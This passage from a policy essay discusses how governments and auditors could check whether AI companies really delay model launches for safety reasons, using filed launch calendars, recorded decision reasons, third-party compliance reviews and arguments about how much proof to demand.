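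**Confidential records of planned launch dates** would address the biggest gap in the evidence on delays, though the idea has no prominent advocate. A company would give an outside body its planned date for each major model, then report every change and the reason for it. After the launch, the outside body could publish the length of any delay without revealing the company's plans to rivals. It would also learn when the company brought a launch forward.

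The company might file an unrealistically early date to make an ordinary launch look like a delay. But that is much harder than inventing a reason afterwards, because the company would have to start the deception months in advance and keep it consistent with its orders for computing capacity and its promises to customers.

An auditor would be well placed to keep these dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors should have secure access to governance records, information on how a company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. Much of this is at least as sensitive as a launch calendar, and a few auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

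Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. They recommend that the most advanced developers reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, an auditor would therefore have to accept some risk that Halden's calendar was false. That risk would be considerably lower if Halden filed its dates early and couldn't edit them later.

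**Published reasons for decisions** are already required when companies change their frameworks, but not when they choose a launch date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how companies make safety decisions and to report their reasoning, with a full version for the board and sometimes for regulators, and a shorter one for the public. For a release, the useful details would be the finding or rule that managers considered, the date they would otherwise have chosen, and who made the decision. A company's own explanation is weak evidence by itself, but it is much stronger if it matches a calendar the company filed before it knew about the problem.

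Outside reviewers could bring these records together. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to compliance reviews. Neither type of review covers what the company would have done without the framework, but a reviewer who already has the minutes and can interview staff could investigate that too with little extra work.

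### How much proof to demand

Such records are still rare, so governments have to decide what to do with weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited" and that the effectiveness of company safety frameworks is uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, the public has little information, and there are no standard outside audits. The report also finds it unclear how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what prevents them from keeping the rest. Evidence on compliance and risk is therefore lacking even before considering the harder problem of the baseline. The investigations and embedded evaluators of summer and autumn 2026 have since added some evidence, but mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic.

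Some people think governments should accept a lower standard of proof when the harm might be irreversible. Stelling and colleagues explain that industries such as aviation became safer partly by learning from accidents, but an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could be too large to learn from afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

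Suppose a testing rule costs society 1 unit a year and would prevent an expected loss of 20 units a year if it changed what developers did. The rule is worth keeping if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of working. Even the 39 per cent from Halden's punctual framework is well above that threshold. A government that demanded 95 per cent before keeping the rule would be making a serious mistake.

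One objection to a low standard is that it rewards gestures. If 39 per cent is enough for Halden to get credit for restraint, Halden can earn that credit with a document and has no reason to delay a launch. A competitor that gives up a month of sales gets no more credit. Bengio and colleagues raise a related worry, that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A ministry that has spent three years promoting safety frameworks will be reluctant to find out that they changed nothing.

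Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The case for a low standard is strongest when a government is deciding whether to adopt or keep a precaution that imposes little burden, because little is lost if it proves useless. When a government is deciding whether to trust developers and forgo stronger measures, the reply is at its strongest. Irreversible harm is then a reason to demand more proof, since the dangerous mistake is to believe that a company is restrained when it isn't. A parliament that dropped a bill because of Halden's framework would have a 61 per cent chance of being wrong about the company. Even after the cancelled launch, the chance would be 13 per cent.

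A high standard could be unfair to a company that gave something up but can't prove it. Halden might postpone a launch because of an institute's finding and get no credit, because the only evidence is its own statement. It would have less reason to do the same next time. Halden could meet the standard by lodging its planned launch dates with an auditor in advance, and companies that expect to make such sacrifices should want that option.
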